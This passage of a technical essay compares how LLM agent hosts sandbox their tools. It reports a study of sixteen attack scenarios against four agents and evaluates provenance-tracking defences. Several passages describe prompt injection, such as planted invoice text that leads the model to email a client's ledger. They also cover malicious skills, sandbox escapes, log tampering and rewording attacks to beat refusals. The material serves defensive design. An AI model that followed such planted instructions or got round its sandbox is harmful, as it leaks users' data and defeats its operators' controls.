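The first question is easy to answer wrongly. A tool that shows a project's Git status takes no arguments from the model and appears only to read. But Git's settings can name programs for Git to run, and a stranger may have written the settings in a downloaded project. In that case the stranger picks an input that carries authority, so the tool belongs in a sandbox. The second question needs judgement. A PDF reader's purpose limits it to one file, but a crafted invoice might exploit a bug in its parser. Grida's rule sorts operations by their design, so somebody still has to estimate how likely the code is to depart from that design.

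### Gaps in IronClaw and Zed

IronClaw's WebAssembly isolation covers tools that the agent calls directly but not Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, as Pirch and colleagues noted. IronClaw's developer guide confirms this for version 0.24.0. It describes an MCP server as an external process "with full system access (no sandbox)" that manages its own credentials, and notes that IronClaw cannot prevent such a server from leaking data. The guide recommends WebAssembly for tools that handle sensitive credentials, such as those for banking or sending email, and MCP where a good server already exists.

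The model receives the same kinds of information for a WebAssembly tool and an MCP tool: a name, a description of the arguments and a result. A user can therefore replace a WebAssembly tool with an MCP server that does the same job, and nothing in the agent's behaviour will show that the tool is no longer sandboxed.

IronClaw's developers have since rebuilt the program. *feat(reborn): add shared runtime HTTP egress* (zmanian, 2026), merged in April 2026, sends web requests from WebAssembly tools, scripts and MCP connections through one shared component. For local MCP servers that run as separate programs, the new code fails closed until the project can control their network access. The change also adds a test that fails if the code for running tools uses an HTTP library directly, so a later contributor cannot easily add a second route by accident. IronClaw (2026) published the first release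 candidate of the rebuild in July. It cannot import the old version's settings, so existing users have to install it afresh to get the new design.

Zed's sandbox covers only two of its agent's tools, the terminal and the page fetcher. The agent's other tools follow Zed's permission settings but run outside the operating-system sandbox. Extensions, the built-in Git client, the user's own terminal tabs and language servers (programs that analyse code as the user edits it) also run outside the sandbox.

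Zed's choice to leave its built-in file editor outside the sandbox is consistent with Grida's rule, because Zed's own code limits what the editor does. Zed also leaves external agents outside, which is harder to justify. They choose their own commands, and Grida's rule requires a sandbox around each agent's whole process tree.

Besides Git hooks, a sandboxed command can write other files that a program outside the sandbox may later run. For example, some Rust projects contain code that a language server runs automatically. Zed advises users to turn off language servers that do this and to review the agent's changes before committing them. Grida instead requires the host to either confine the language server too or prevent it from running the project's code. That is safer, since few users know which of their tools run code from a project. But no host can cover every case, because if the user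 later runs the project's build script in an ordinary terminal, the script has all the user's permissions.

### NemoClaw and a sandbox around the whole agent

NVIDIA's NemoClaw avoids most of these gaps by running the whole agent in a sandbox. A separate program, OpenShell, creates the sandbox and applies rules for files, processes and network access. When Pirch and colleagues studied NemoClaw in May 2026, it was a wrapper for OpenClaw. NVIDIA's current documentation still describes the whole agent as running inside the sandbox, and adds two more agents, Hermes and LangChain Deep Agents Code.

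NemoClaw combines this enclosure with a broker. Keys for the model's provider stay outside the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Set Up MCP Servers*, the agent holds only a placeholder for a remote MCP server's credential. OpenShell substitutes the real credential only after checking the request's destination, path and MCP method, among other things. An earlier design used a separate proxy on the host, which would have added a second set of authorization rules and another program for attackers to target.

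Some credentials are still stored inside the sandbox, such as the session credentials created when a user connects WhatsApp by scanning a code, and a hostile tool may be able to read them. The sandbox also does not cover an MCP server on another machine. OpenShell can control which requests the agent sends to that server but not what the server does with them.

The tools inside NemoClaw's sandbox have little protection from each other. Pirch and colleagues found that a malicious skill could still register its own tools or redirect a trusted tool to different code. NemoClaw also keeps the agent's home folder when it rebuilds a sandbox, which preserves the user's work but may also preserve a file that a hostile tool has altered.

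OpenShell can also support a narrower placement. OpenClaw can isolate its tools with OpenShell, Docker, Podman or a remote machine reached over SSH. When it uses OpenShell this way, the Gateway, OpenClaw's host program, stays outside the sandbox with its credentials, and a confined shell command cannot read the Gateway's memory. But OpenClaw's plugins run in the Gateway's process, so they are outside the sandbox too. If NemoClaw runs the same OpenClaw installation, the plugins are inside the sandbox. The narrower placement is therefore better against hostile commands and the wider one against hostile plugins. A user worried about both could put the whole agent in one sandbox and run its commands in smaller sandboxes inside it, if the outer sandbox permits nesting.

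### When isolation is unavailable

A host's sandbox may be unavailable, for example because bubblewrap isn't installed, the Linux distribution blocks user namespaces, or the user is on Windows. The host can then refuse the operation or run it unprotected, with or without a warning. Products differ in which they do, and in whether they use a sandbox by default.

| Product | Default | If isolation is missing or incomplete |
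|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Off; commands run on the Gateway's machine without prompts | Fails if the user explicitly chose a sandbox |
| Zed | On since release 1.14, for two tools | On Linux, may run the command unprotected and show a warning |
| Nanobot (May 2026) | Off | Has no sandbox on Windows or macOS |
| NemoClaw | The whole agent runs in a sandbox | Limits on enforcement vary by host |
| Grida's desktop application | Restricts its host process on macOS and Linux | On Windows, withholds the shell and external agents but not file tools |

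OpenClaw's default is the weakest of these for a new user, because the agent runs with the operator's own permissions. The project describes OpenClaw as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, which makes that a reasonable starting point. But the agent also reads web pages, documents and third-party skills, and the assumption of trust doesn't cover those. The default Docker or Podman sandbox, which the user has to turn on, is fairly strict, with no network, a read-only root folder and no administrator privileges. OpenClaw also has a command that prints the protection currently in effect, which helps because the setting makes no visible difference to ordinary work.

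Nanobot's developers leave its sandbox off so that the program behaves the same on every operating system, but Zed enabled sandboxing for all users. On Linux, Zed puts its warning in the tool's output, so the user sees it only after the command has run. Claude Code also runs commands unprotected by default when its sandbox is missing.

Under Grida's rule, the host withholds any operation it cannot confine and keeps the rest of the agent working. If bubblewrap is missing, the bookkeeper loses the shell but can still ask for an invoice summary from a tool that does not need bubblewrap. The user may choose to run commands without a sandbox, but the host must label this choice clearly and never fall back to it when a sandbox fails to start. Grida does not yet fully follow this rule. Its *Desktop agent authority* acknowledges that on Windows the file tools remain available without the intended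 restrictions on the host.

Similarly, according to IronClaw, its rebuild gives the agent free access to a trusted laptop only if the user selects a named profile and confirms it with a separate option. In that mode, IronClaw does not offer its web interface to other machines.

Refusing requests can weaken protection, because a user whose agent keeps failing may turn the sandbox off for good. It can also lead to a broader grant. In Windows Subsystem for Linux, Zed cannot limit a command to particular websites, so it rejects any request for access to just one, and the agent has to request access to the whole network instead. Zed is right not to promise a limit it cannot enforce, but a user who only wanted to allow one download site must either allow the whole network or give up the download.

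A host with several kinds of sandbox needs a way to decide which is good enough. The Go project described earlier compares an action's level of trust with the isolation available. An older version of its sandbox package, documented on pkg.go.dev, ranks isolation on a scale of six levels:

1. a restricted working folder
2. confinement by the kernel
3. a container
4. a separate program that handles system calls, as gVisor does
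5. a small virtual machine
6. a remote machine

Model-written commands need at least the second level, and untrusted code needs at least the fifth. A sandbox that does not report its level counts as first-level. If no sandbox on the machine meets the required level, the package returns an error classed as a policy refusal, so that the agent does not treat it as a temporary fault and retry.

The package has one exception, a baseline mode that may run a command unconfined if confinement fails, but even this mode never drops a network restriction. The scale measures only how well a sandbox would contain an attack on the system, and the package handles network access separately. This is sensible because a virtual machine with an open connection can leak invoices that a much weaker sandbox without network access would keep in.

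### Combining layers

A host can nest several boundaries so that a bug in one does not expose everything. For the invoice summariser, the arrangement could look like this:

```
host: grants and dispatcher
├── broker: exchange-rate token, connection to rates.example
└── bubblewrap sandbox: client A's invoices, no network,
    │                   one socket to the broker
    └── WebAssembly runtime
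        └── summariser
```

| Layer | What it adds | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Refuses a misled model's call before the summariser starts | Anything the summariser does after it starts |
| WebAssembly | Leaves hostile code with no system calls, only the host's functions | Bugs in the runtime and careless host functions |
| Bubblewrap | Leaves an escaped module with client A's invoices and no network | Kernel bugs and mistakes in the list of mounts |
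| Broker | Keeps the token out of an escaped module's reach | Misuse of the requests that the broker accepts |

A hostile summariser would need to exploit two bugs to read the SSH key, one in the runtime and then one in the kernel. Copying the token would also take a runtime bug, plus one in either the broker or the kernel. WebAssembly also makes bubblewrap harder to escape, because a module cannot attack the kernel directly until it has broken out of the runtime.

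The layers do not protect against a mistake they share. The host would probably generate the list of mounts, the module's folder permissions and the broker's rules from the same recorded grant. If that grant names client B's folder by mistake, every layer will allow the summariser to read it.

The broker needs its own source of authority for the same reason. A reviewer of zmanian's change asked who decides which secret a web request carries. If the tool can decide, a hostile tool can attach the bookkeeper's banking token to any request that the network rules allow. The reviewer wanted the host to confirm that the tool had declared the secret, that the caller was approved to use it, that the secret was allowed to go to that address, and that the host had chosen where in the request to put it. The request would still have to pass the network rules. zmanian then documented that instructions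 for attaching secrets must come from the host, never from a tool or plugin.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that checks on tool calls and confinement by the operating system each leave a gap that the other covers. A check on a call's arguments does not cover a program that the tool starts later. The kernel can monitor that program but cannot distinguish a planted instruction from other text in a file. The paper proposes a layer that translates each call's permissions into rules on system calls and tracks every process the tool starts. This would link the dispatcher's decision to the kernel's enforcement, but would also add a large new component to the trusted computing base.

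*Tool-Dispatch Finality* (2026), an IETF draft and not an adopted standard, points out that a sandboxed agent allowed to send email can still send the wrong one. Slides from UT Austin recommend another layer for such actions, in which the agent prepares the exact changes, a person approves them, and the software confirms that nothing has changed since the approval before applying them. The bookkeeper could approve a finished report this way before the host sends it to a client.

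### What the layers cost

The placement of the boundary affects total startup time as much as the sandboxing mechanism does. A sandbox around the whole agent starts once, while a sandbox around each tool call starts again for every call. A Firecracker virtual machine takes up to 125 milliseconds to start, so starting a new one for each of 200 calls would add as much as 25 seconds. A lighter sandbox, such as the one that Capsicum's developers built for gzip in 2010, would add about half a second over the same 200 calls.

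A model often takes several seconds to choose its next call, so a delay of an eighth of a second before each call would be hard to notice. The delay would matter more for a tool that the agent calls thousands of times from a script. Each of these figures describes a single layer, and they can't simply be added up for the nested design, because WebAssembly mainly slows computation while a broker mainly delays each request. A developer has to time the whole arrangement with the tools it will run.

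IronClaw reduces the overhead of its sandboxes by compiling each tool only once. Native programs can also repeat work in a fresh sandbox. A Rust build, for example, has to recompile every library unless the host mounts a folder of earlier results. If that folder is writable, a hostile build can alter the saved results, and the next build may include the hostile code. The host can avoid this by mounting the folder read-only and letting only a trusted build update it.

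## What a misbehaving tool can still do under each design

The choice among the four designs matters most when a tool is hostile, and least when the tool's code is sound but someone has misled the model. Suppose the bookkeeper runs the invoice summariser under each design in turn.

With in-process enforcement, a dispatcher checks each call and then runs the summariser inside the host. The WebAssembly version also runs in the host's process, with an IronClaw-style grant for one folder and one web service. The bubblewrap version has no network access and reads exchange rates from a file the host saved beforehand. The broker version runs in the same bubblewrap sandbox but can request rates from a broker while it works. If the tool were unconfined, a broker would protect only what the broker alone holds. In all four cases, the attacker is assumed to have no working exploit for the runtime, the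 kernel or the broker.

### The summariser misdirected, faulty and hostile

Suppose a line of text in an invoice leads the model to request a summary of client B's folder. The summariser's code is sound, but it is misdirected because it would carry out the request. In every design, the host can compare the request with the grant before the summariser starts, so a dispatcher alone can block this request as well as the other three designs can. Those designs help only if the comparison has a bug. For example, if a careless comparison of names lets `client-a-disputes` through, the in-process summariser reads that folder, but the bubblewrap version can't because the folder isn't visible inside its sandbox. No design stops a harmful request that stays within the grant, such as one for a summary that omits one supplier's invoices.

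A faulty summariser can misbehave even when the request is proper. Suppose it opens every file in client A's folder, and one of them is a symbolic link to client B's ledger. The in-process version reads the ledger. Under bubblewrap, the link's target doesn't exist inside the sandbox, so the read fails. In WebAssembly, WASI's directory rule would block the link, but a host function that takes a path as text, like IronClaw's, blocks it only if the host opens the file safely.

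If a bug in a native PDF library crashes the in-process summariser, the host may stop too, along with any other job it was running. In the other three designs, the host receives an error and can continue. None of the four designs catches an arithmetic mistake in the totals.

A hostile summariser can accept a permitted request and then do something else. The table shows what it could reach.

| Target | In-process checks | WebAssembly | Bubblewrap | Bubblewrap with a broker |
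|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH key | Can read and copy it | Cannot reach it | Cannot reach it | Cannot reach it |
| Client B's files | Can read, change and delete them | Cannot reach them, unless the host's file function follows a stray link | Cannot reach them, unless client A's folder contains a hard link to one or the host left one open | Same as bubblewrap |
| Exchange-rate token | Can copy it | Cannot copy it, but can use it in requests | Can neither copy nor use it | Cannot copy it, but can use it to look up rates |
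| Unapproved destinations | Can contact any address | Cannot contact them | Cannot contact them | Cannot contact them |
| Host memory | Can read and change it | Cannot address it, though timing attacks may reveal some of it | Cannot reach it | Cannot reach it |
| Processor time, memory and disk space | Can use them up and freeze the host | Can use only what the host's limits allow | Can use them up, unless the host sets separate limits | Same as bubblewrap, but the broker limits the number of requests |

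A misbehaving summariser can do by far the most damage when it runs in-process, because it shares the host's memory and permissions. The danger is smaller than the in-process column suggests for a bookkeeper who runs only well-reviewed tools.

What the summariser can do with the token differs between designs partly because it gets its exchange rates in different ways. Bubblewrap has no feature for protecting tokens, and the token is absent from the sandbox only because the host looked up the rates first. The WebAssembly version writes most of the request that carries the token, so it can misuse the token in more ways than the broker version, which chooses only two currencies and a date.

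None of the three confined versions can contact an address of its own choosing, but two can still pass information to the exchange-rate service. The WebAssembly version can put the text of an invoice in a request. The broker version can encode only a few bytes in its choice of rates, and the bubblewrap version can't send anything while it runs.

Bubblewrap offers less protection against resource exhaustion than WebAssembly, because WebAssembly runtimes can limit fuel and memory themselves, whereas a host using bubblewrap has to set such limits separately. The build and test runner blq does this by combining bubblewrap with control groups. Its presets allow tests 60 seconds and 512 MB of memory, and builds five minutes and 2 GB. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Image Hardening* describes how NemoClaw caps a sandbox at 512 processes to stop programs that keep starting copies of themselves. The in-process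 summariser is the hardest to stop. Few languages can safely end one part of a running process, so the host may have to restart.

### Harm within the permissions the host granted

A summariser that never leaves its sandbox can still replace a supplier's bank account number in the report with an attacker's. If the bookkeeper uses that number to pay the supplier, the attacker gets the money, even though every boundary worked as designed.

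The host can reduce this risk by accepting less from the tool. Instead of a finished document, the summariser could return only invoice numbers, amounts and account numbers. Trusted code would then add up the amounts, compare the account numbers with those on file, and write the report. The summariser could still misstate an amount, but the bookkeeper would have less to check. Giving each job its own empty output folder also prevents a hostile tool from altering earlier reports.

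The summariser's result also goes into the conversation, where it can influence the model's next call. A summariser with no network access could return a normal summary followed by an instruction to email client B's ledger to "the auditor". If the agent has one tool that can read the ledger and another that can send email, the model may use both. The summariser would then have caused a leak that its sandbox stops it from carrying out directly.

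Pirch and colleagues compare this with an old problem in computer hardware. Programs keep instructions and data in the same memory, so an attacker could supply data that the processor would run as instructions. Operating systems can now mark areas of memory as data only, and the processor will not run anything stored there. Language models have no equivalent, and current models cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

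An instruction from a tool may also influence the model long after the job ends. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied keep long-term notes in text files, and agents commonly shorten long conversations to save space. The instruction may survive in the notes or the shortened text. A host can limit this by accepting only fixed fields from a tool, such as dates and amounts, which leave little room for an instruction. It could also show a tool's free text only to the bookkeeper, not to the model.

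Showing the text directly in a terminal brings back the danger of control sequences. According to Wasmtime's security documentation, these can make some terminals run commands or reveal the output of earlier ones. A hostile tool might also use them to mislead the user, for example by hiding part of a command that the host is asking the user to approve.

The choice of sandbox makes little difference when a tool's output contains terminal control sequences, because the host prints the text. Bubblewrap's `--new-session` option cuts the tool off from the terminal, but it doesn't clean output that the host displays later. For a plain report, the host can remove all control sequences. Text editors and programs with coloured output need some of them, and Wasmtime's developers are working on a standard for using them safely.

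### Files that a trusted program runs later

A tool can also leave a file in a permitted folder that takes effect after the tool's sandbox has closed. If the summariser writes its report as a spreadsheet, a cell can contain a formula, and the spreadsheet program may evaluate it with the bookkeeper's permissions when the bookkeeper opens the file. A plain text report avoids this problem, but it is harder for coding agents to avoid because their job is to produce files that other programs run.

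According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code starts some programs outside its sandbox with the user's full access, including hooks, local tool servers, language servers and the status line command. As in Zed, a sandboxed command may be able to change what these programs do by editing project files they read. To confine these programs too, the user can run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

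Another approach is to check a change before it takes effect. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, which does this for coding agents. When the model proposes a change to a project, trusted code works out which files would change and how. It rejects dangerous changes, such as a new script that runs during installation or an edit that turns off automatic tests. If it accepts the change, it authorises only that exact change to that exact version of the project. CXI lets an agent copy untrusted text into a comment, but treats the text as untrusted again if another program acts on it.

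In Santos-Grueiro's 400 runs of CXI on coding tasks, no unauthorised change got through. The agents completed 231 runs safely. In 73 runs CXI could not parse the model's output, in 61 it did not authorise a change, and in 35 it made an authorised change that failed to complete the task. The result depends on how well the trusted code recognises dangerous changes. CXI also assumes that the tools are trustworthy, so it addresses a misled model but not a hostile tool.

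### Sixteen attacks on four agents

In a May 2026 study, Pirch and colleagues wrote 16 attack scenarios and tested OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw against them. In eleven, the attacker sent the agent messages through a chat service, and in the other five the attack came through a skill.

The researchers installed each agent in its own virtual machine and restored a clean copy before every test. An eBPF monitor in the kernel recorded what the agent and its child processes did, such as writing to a protected file, so the researchers could detect an attack's effects without relying on the agent's own account. They ran each scenario up to three times and counted the attack as successful if it reached its goal at least once. All four agents used the same model, Qwen3.5-122B, and mostly default settings. The main exception was Nanobot's sandbox, which the researchers turned on, as the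 project recommends.

The table shows how many attacks succeeded, out of those that applied to each agent.

| Type of attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the agent to run extra commands or code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Crossing between users, between skills, or into the agent's memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Getting past the sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
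| Sending messages or web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Tampering with logs or evading audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| **Total** | **16 of 16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11 of 16** |

The five sandboxing scenarios had goals such as replacing the agent's code, reading credentials from the user's home folder and changing the agent's configuration. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. Against the other three agents, 13 of 15 attempts failed. One of the two successful attempts changed IronClaw's configuration, and the other revealed the standing instructions that NemoClaw gives its model. Pirch and colleagues attribute both to minor mistakes in how the developers applied the protection.

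Two attacks succeeded against every agent. One retrieved another user's private data, and the other sent an unsolicited message to a third person. A sandbox around the tools does not prevent either, because an agent that serves several people can normally read its own stored conversations and send messages. NemoClaw sandboxes the whole agent and showed the same limit. It stopped four of the five sandboxing attacks but none of the five attacks between users, skills and memory.

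Nanobot's sandbox was probably bubblewrap, although Pirch and colleagues do not name the mechanism. In March 2026, kinchahoy (2026), in *feat*, proposed about 50 lines of code to run Nanobot's shell commands in bubblewrap, which would hide everything outside the agent's working folder from them. In April, Nanobot's developers announced "production-ready sandboxing" in version 0.1.5 without naming a mechanism. The sandbox that Pirch and colleagues tested worked only on Linux, which also fits bubblewrap. None of this confirms it, so Nanobot's score of zero is only weak evidence about bubblewrap.

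### Why the scores do not rank the mechanisms

IronClaw and Nanobot were each susceptible to seven attacks, but these totals do not show that WebAssembly and Nanobot's sandbox are equally strong. Four scenarios did not apply to IronClaw, compared with one for Nanobot, so some of IronClaw's protection came from having fewer features rather than from its sandbox.

The study also hardly tested the threat that WebAssembly is designed for, a compiled tool written to attack its runtime. Most scenarios used chat messages instead. The four scenarios that did not apply to IronClaw all involved skills, which left only one skill attack, and that attack failed. IronClaw's seven failures all began with a message to the agent, and none required a module to break out of the runtime.

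The scores also changed when Pirch and colleagues repeated the scenarios for OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models. With GPT-5.5, successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 for OpenClaw and from 7 to 6 for IronClaw. None of the five sandboxing attacks succeeded against OpenClaw with this model, although OpenClaw still had no sandbox. Nanobot got the same sandboxing score because its commands ran in a restricted environment, whereas OpenClaw's result depended on the model's behavior.

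Such refusals are less dependable than a boundary, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. The researchers did not adapt their messages to GPT-5.5 when they tested OpenClaw, so five is probably an underestimate. In one IronClaw scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to reveal another user's secret, but a simple change to the attack overcame the refusal. GPT-5.5 resisted more strongly in the same scenario, retrieving the secret but returning it with parts removed.

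The study is better evidence about the agents as people were likely to install them in the spring of 2026. In it, sandboxes blocked most direct attacks on files and credentials, but attacks through conversations and messages remained easy. The scores are also dated, since IronClaw's developers have rebuilt the program and Pirch and colleagues reported their findings to all four projects.

### Checking where an argument came from

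A single argument can make a call harmful. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to email client A a summary of the latest invoices. The body of the email has to contain text from the invoices, but nothing in an invoice should determine the recipient. A rule that only allows or blocks whole calls cannot enforce this distinction. The agent cannot do the job if the host blocks every email that an invoice has influenced, but a planted instruction can redirect the summary if the host allows them all.

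Several proposals from 2026 therefore track where each argument's value came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of these methods, recommends linking every source, argument and result in a single chain, because a legitimate tool can become unsafe when untrusted text determines its arguments.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called PACT that gives every argument a role. For example, recipients, web addresses and file paths are targets, and the body of an email is content. PACT also gives every value one of four levels of trust, listed here from highest to lowest: trusted constants, the user's request, tool output and external content.

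When a value combines several sources, PACT records them all and uses the lowest level among them:

trust(*v*) = min(trust(*s*₁), …, trust(*s*ₙ))

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the sources of the value *v*. The argument passes only if trust(*v*) is at least the minimum for its role. For example, if a recipient must come from the user's request or a trusted constant, an address from an invoice fails the check, but text from the same invoice may go in the body. PACT also tracks a value's sources through later calls, so the agent cannot raise an address's trust by saving it in a note and reading it back. When Fan and colleagues turned this tracking off in a controlled test, the share of attacks that PACT blocked fell from 100% to 80%.

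PACT was also tested on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacks in simulated banking, office work, chat and travel. With the three strongest of five models, PACT stopped every attack and the agents completed 37 to 45 of the ordinary tasks. CaMeL, an earlier defence that keeps untrusted content away from the model that plans the work, also stopped every attack, but the agents completed only 28 to 30 of the ordinary tasks.

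The improvement over no defence is harder to judge. With no defence, the same three models withstood 24 to 26 of the 27 attacks and completed 45 to 58 tasks. With PACT, each model withstood one to three more attacks but completed 4 to 13 fewer tasks. A benchmark in which more attacks succeed against undefended models would better measure PACT's value.

PACT's guarantee also depends on correct labels. On 20 real tools, its automatic labeling assigned the right role in 87.1% of cases and the right provenance in 77.4%. PACT treats uncertain cases as untrusted, which is safer but blocks some legitimate work.

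Even a perfect provenance check misses a wrong value that comes from a trusted source. If the agent sends client A's summary to client B's address, taken from the bookkeeper's own contact list, the call passes the check. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) addresses this with a system called IntentFlow. It first turns the user's request into a list of what the user authorised, such as a particular recipient or file. Before each call, it compares the important arguments with that list and checks their provenance. It can then allow the call, change it, ask the user or block it.

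A provenance check alone stopped none of 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from a trusted source, while IntentFlow stopped all of them. On a broader set of 200 attacks, 101 succeeded against the provenance check and 24 against IntentFlow. All 24 altered content, such as the subject of an email or the text of a file, rather than a recipient, file path or web address. IntentFlow does not evaluate content, so it would not detect a false account number in the bookkeeper's report.

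These results come from favourable conditions. The attacks were synthetic, and Ameur and colleagues gave IntentFlow correct lists of what the user wanted, correct labels for planted text, and the names of the important arguments. When they instead used lists that a language model had extracted from the requests, no decision on the main set changed, but they note that this set hardly tests extraction. When software had to identify the important arguments for unfamiliar tools, it missed about a quarter of them.

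IntentFlow can also block legitimate work. It allowed all 200 ordinary tasks that matched the main attacks, but only 14 of 30 legitimate requests in a separate test with web services. A version that asked the user about unclear cases completed 28 of the 30, assuming the user always answered correctly. This assumption is optimistic, given how readily Claude Code's users approved its permission prompts.

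PACT and IntentFlow make their checks before the tool runs and don't control what its code does afterwards. A hostile email tool could send the message to the approved recipient and then send a second copy to an attacker. To prevent that, the host could confine the tool and have a broker send each message only to the approved recipient.
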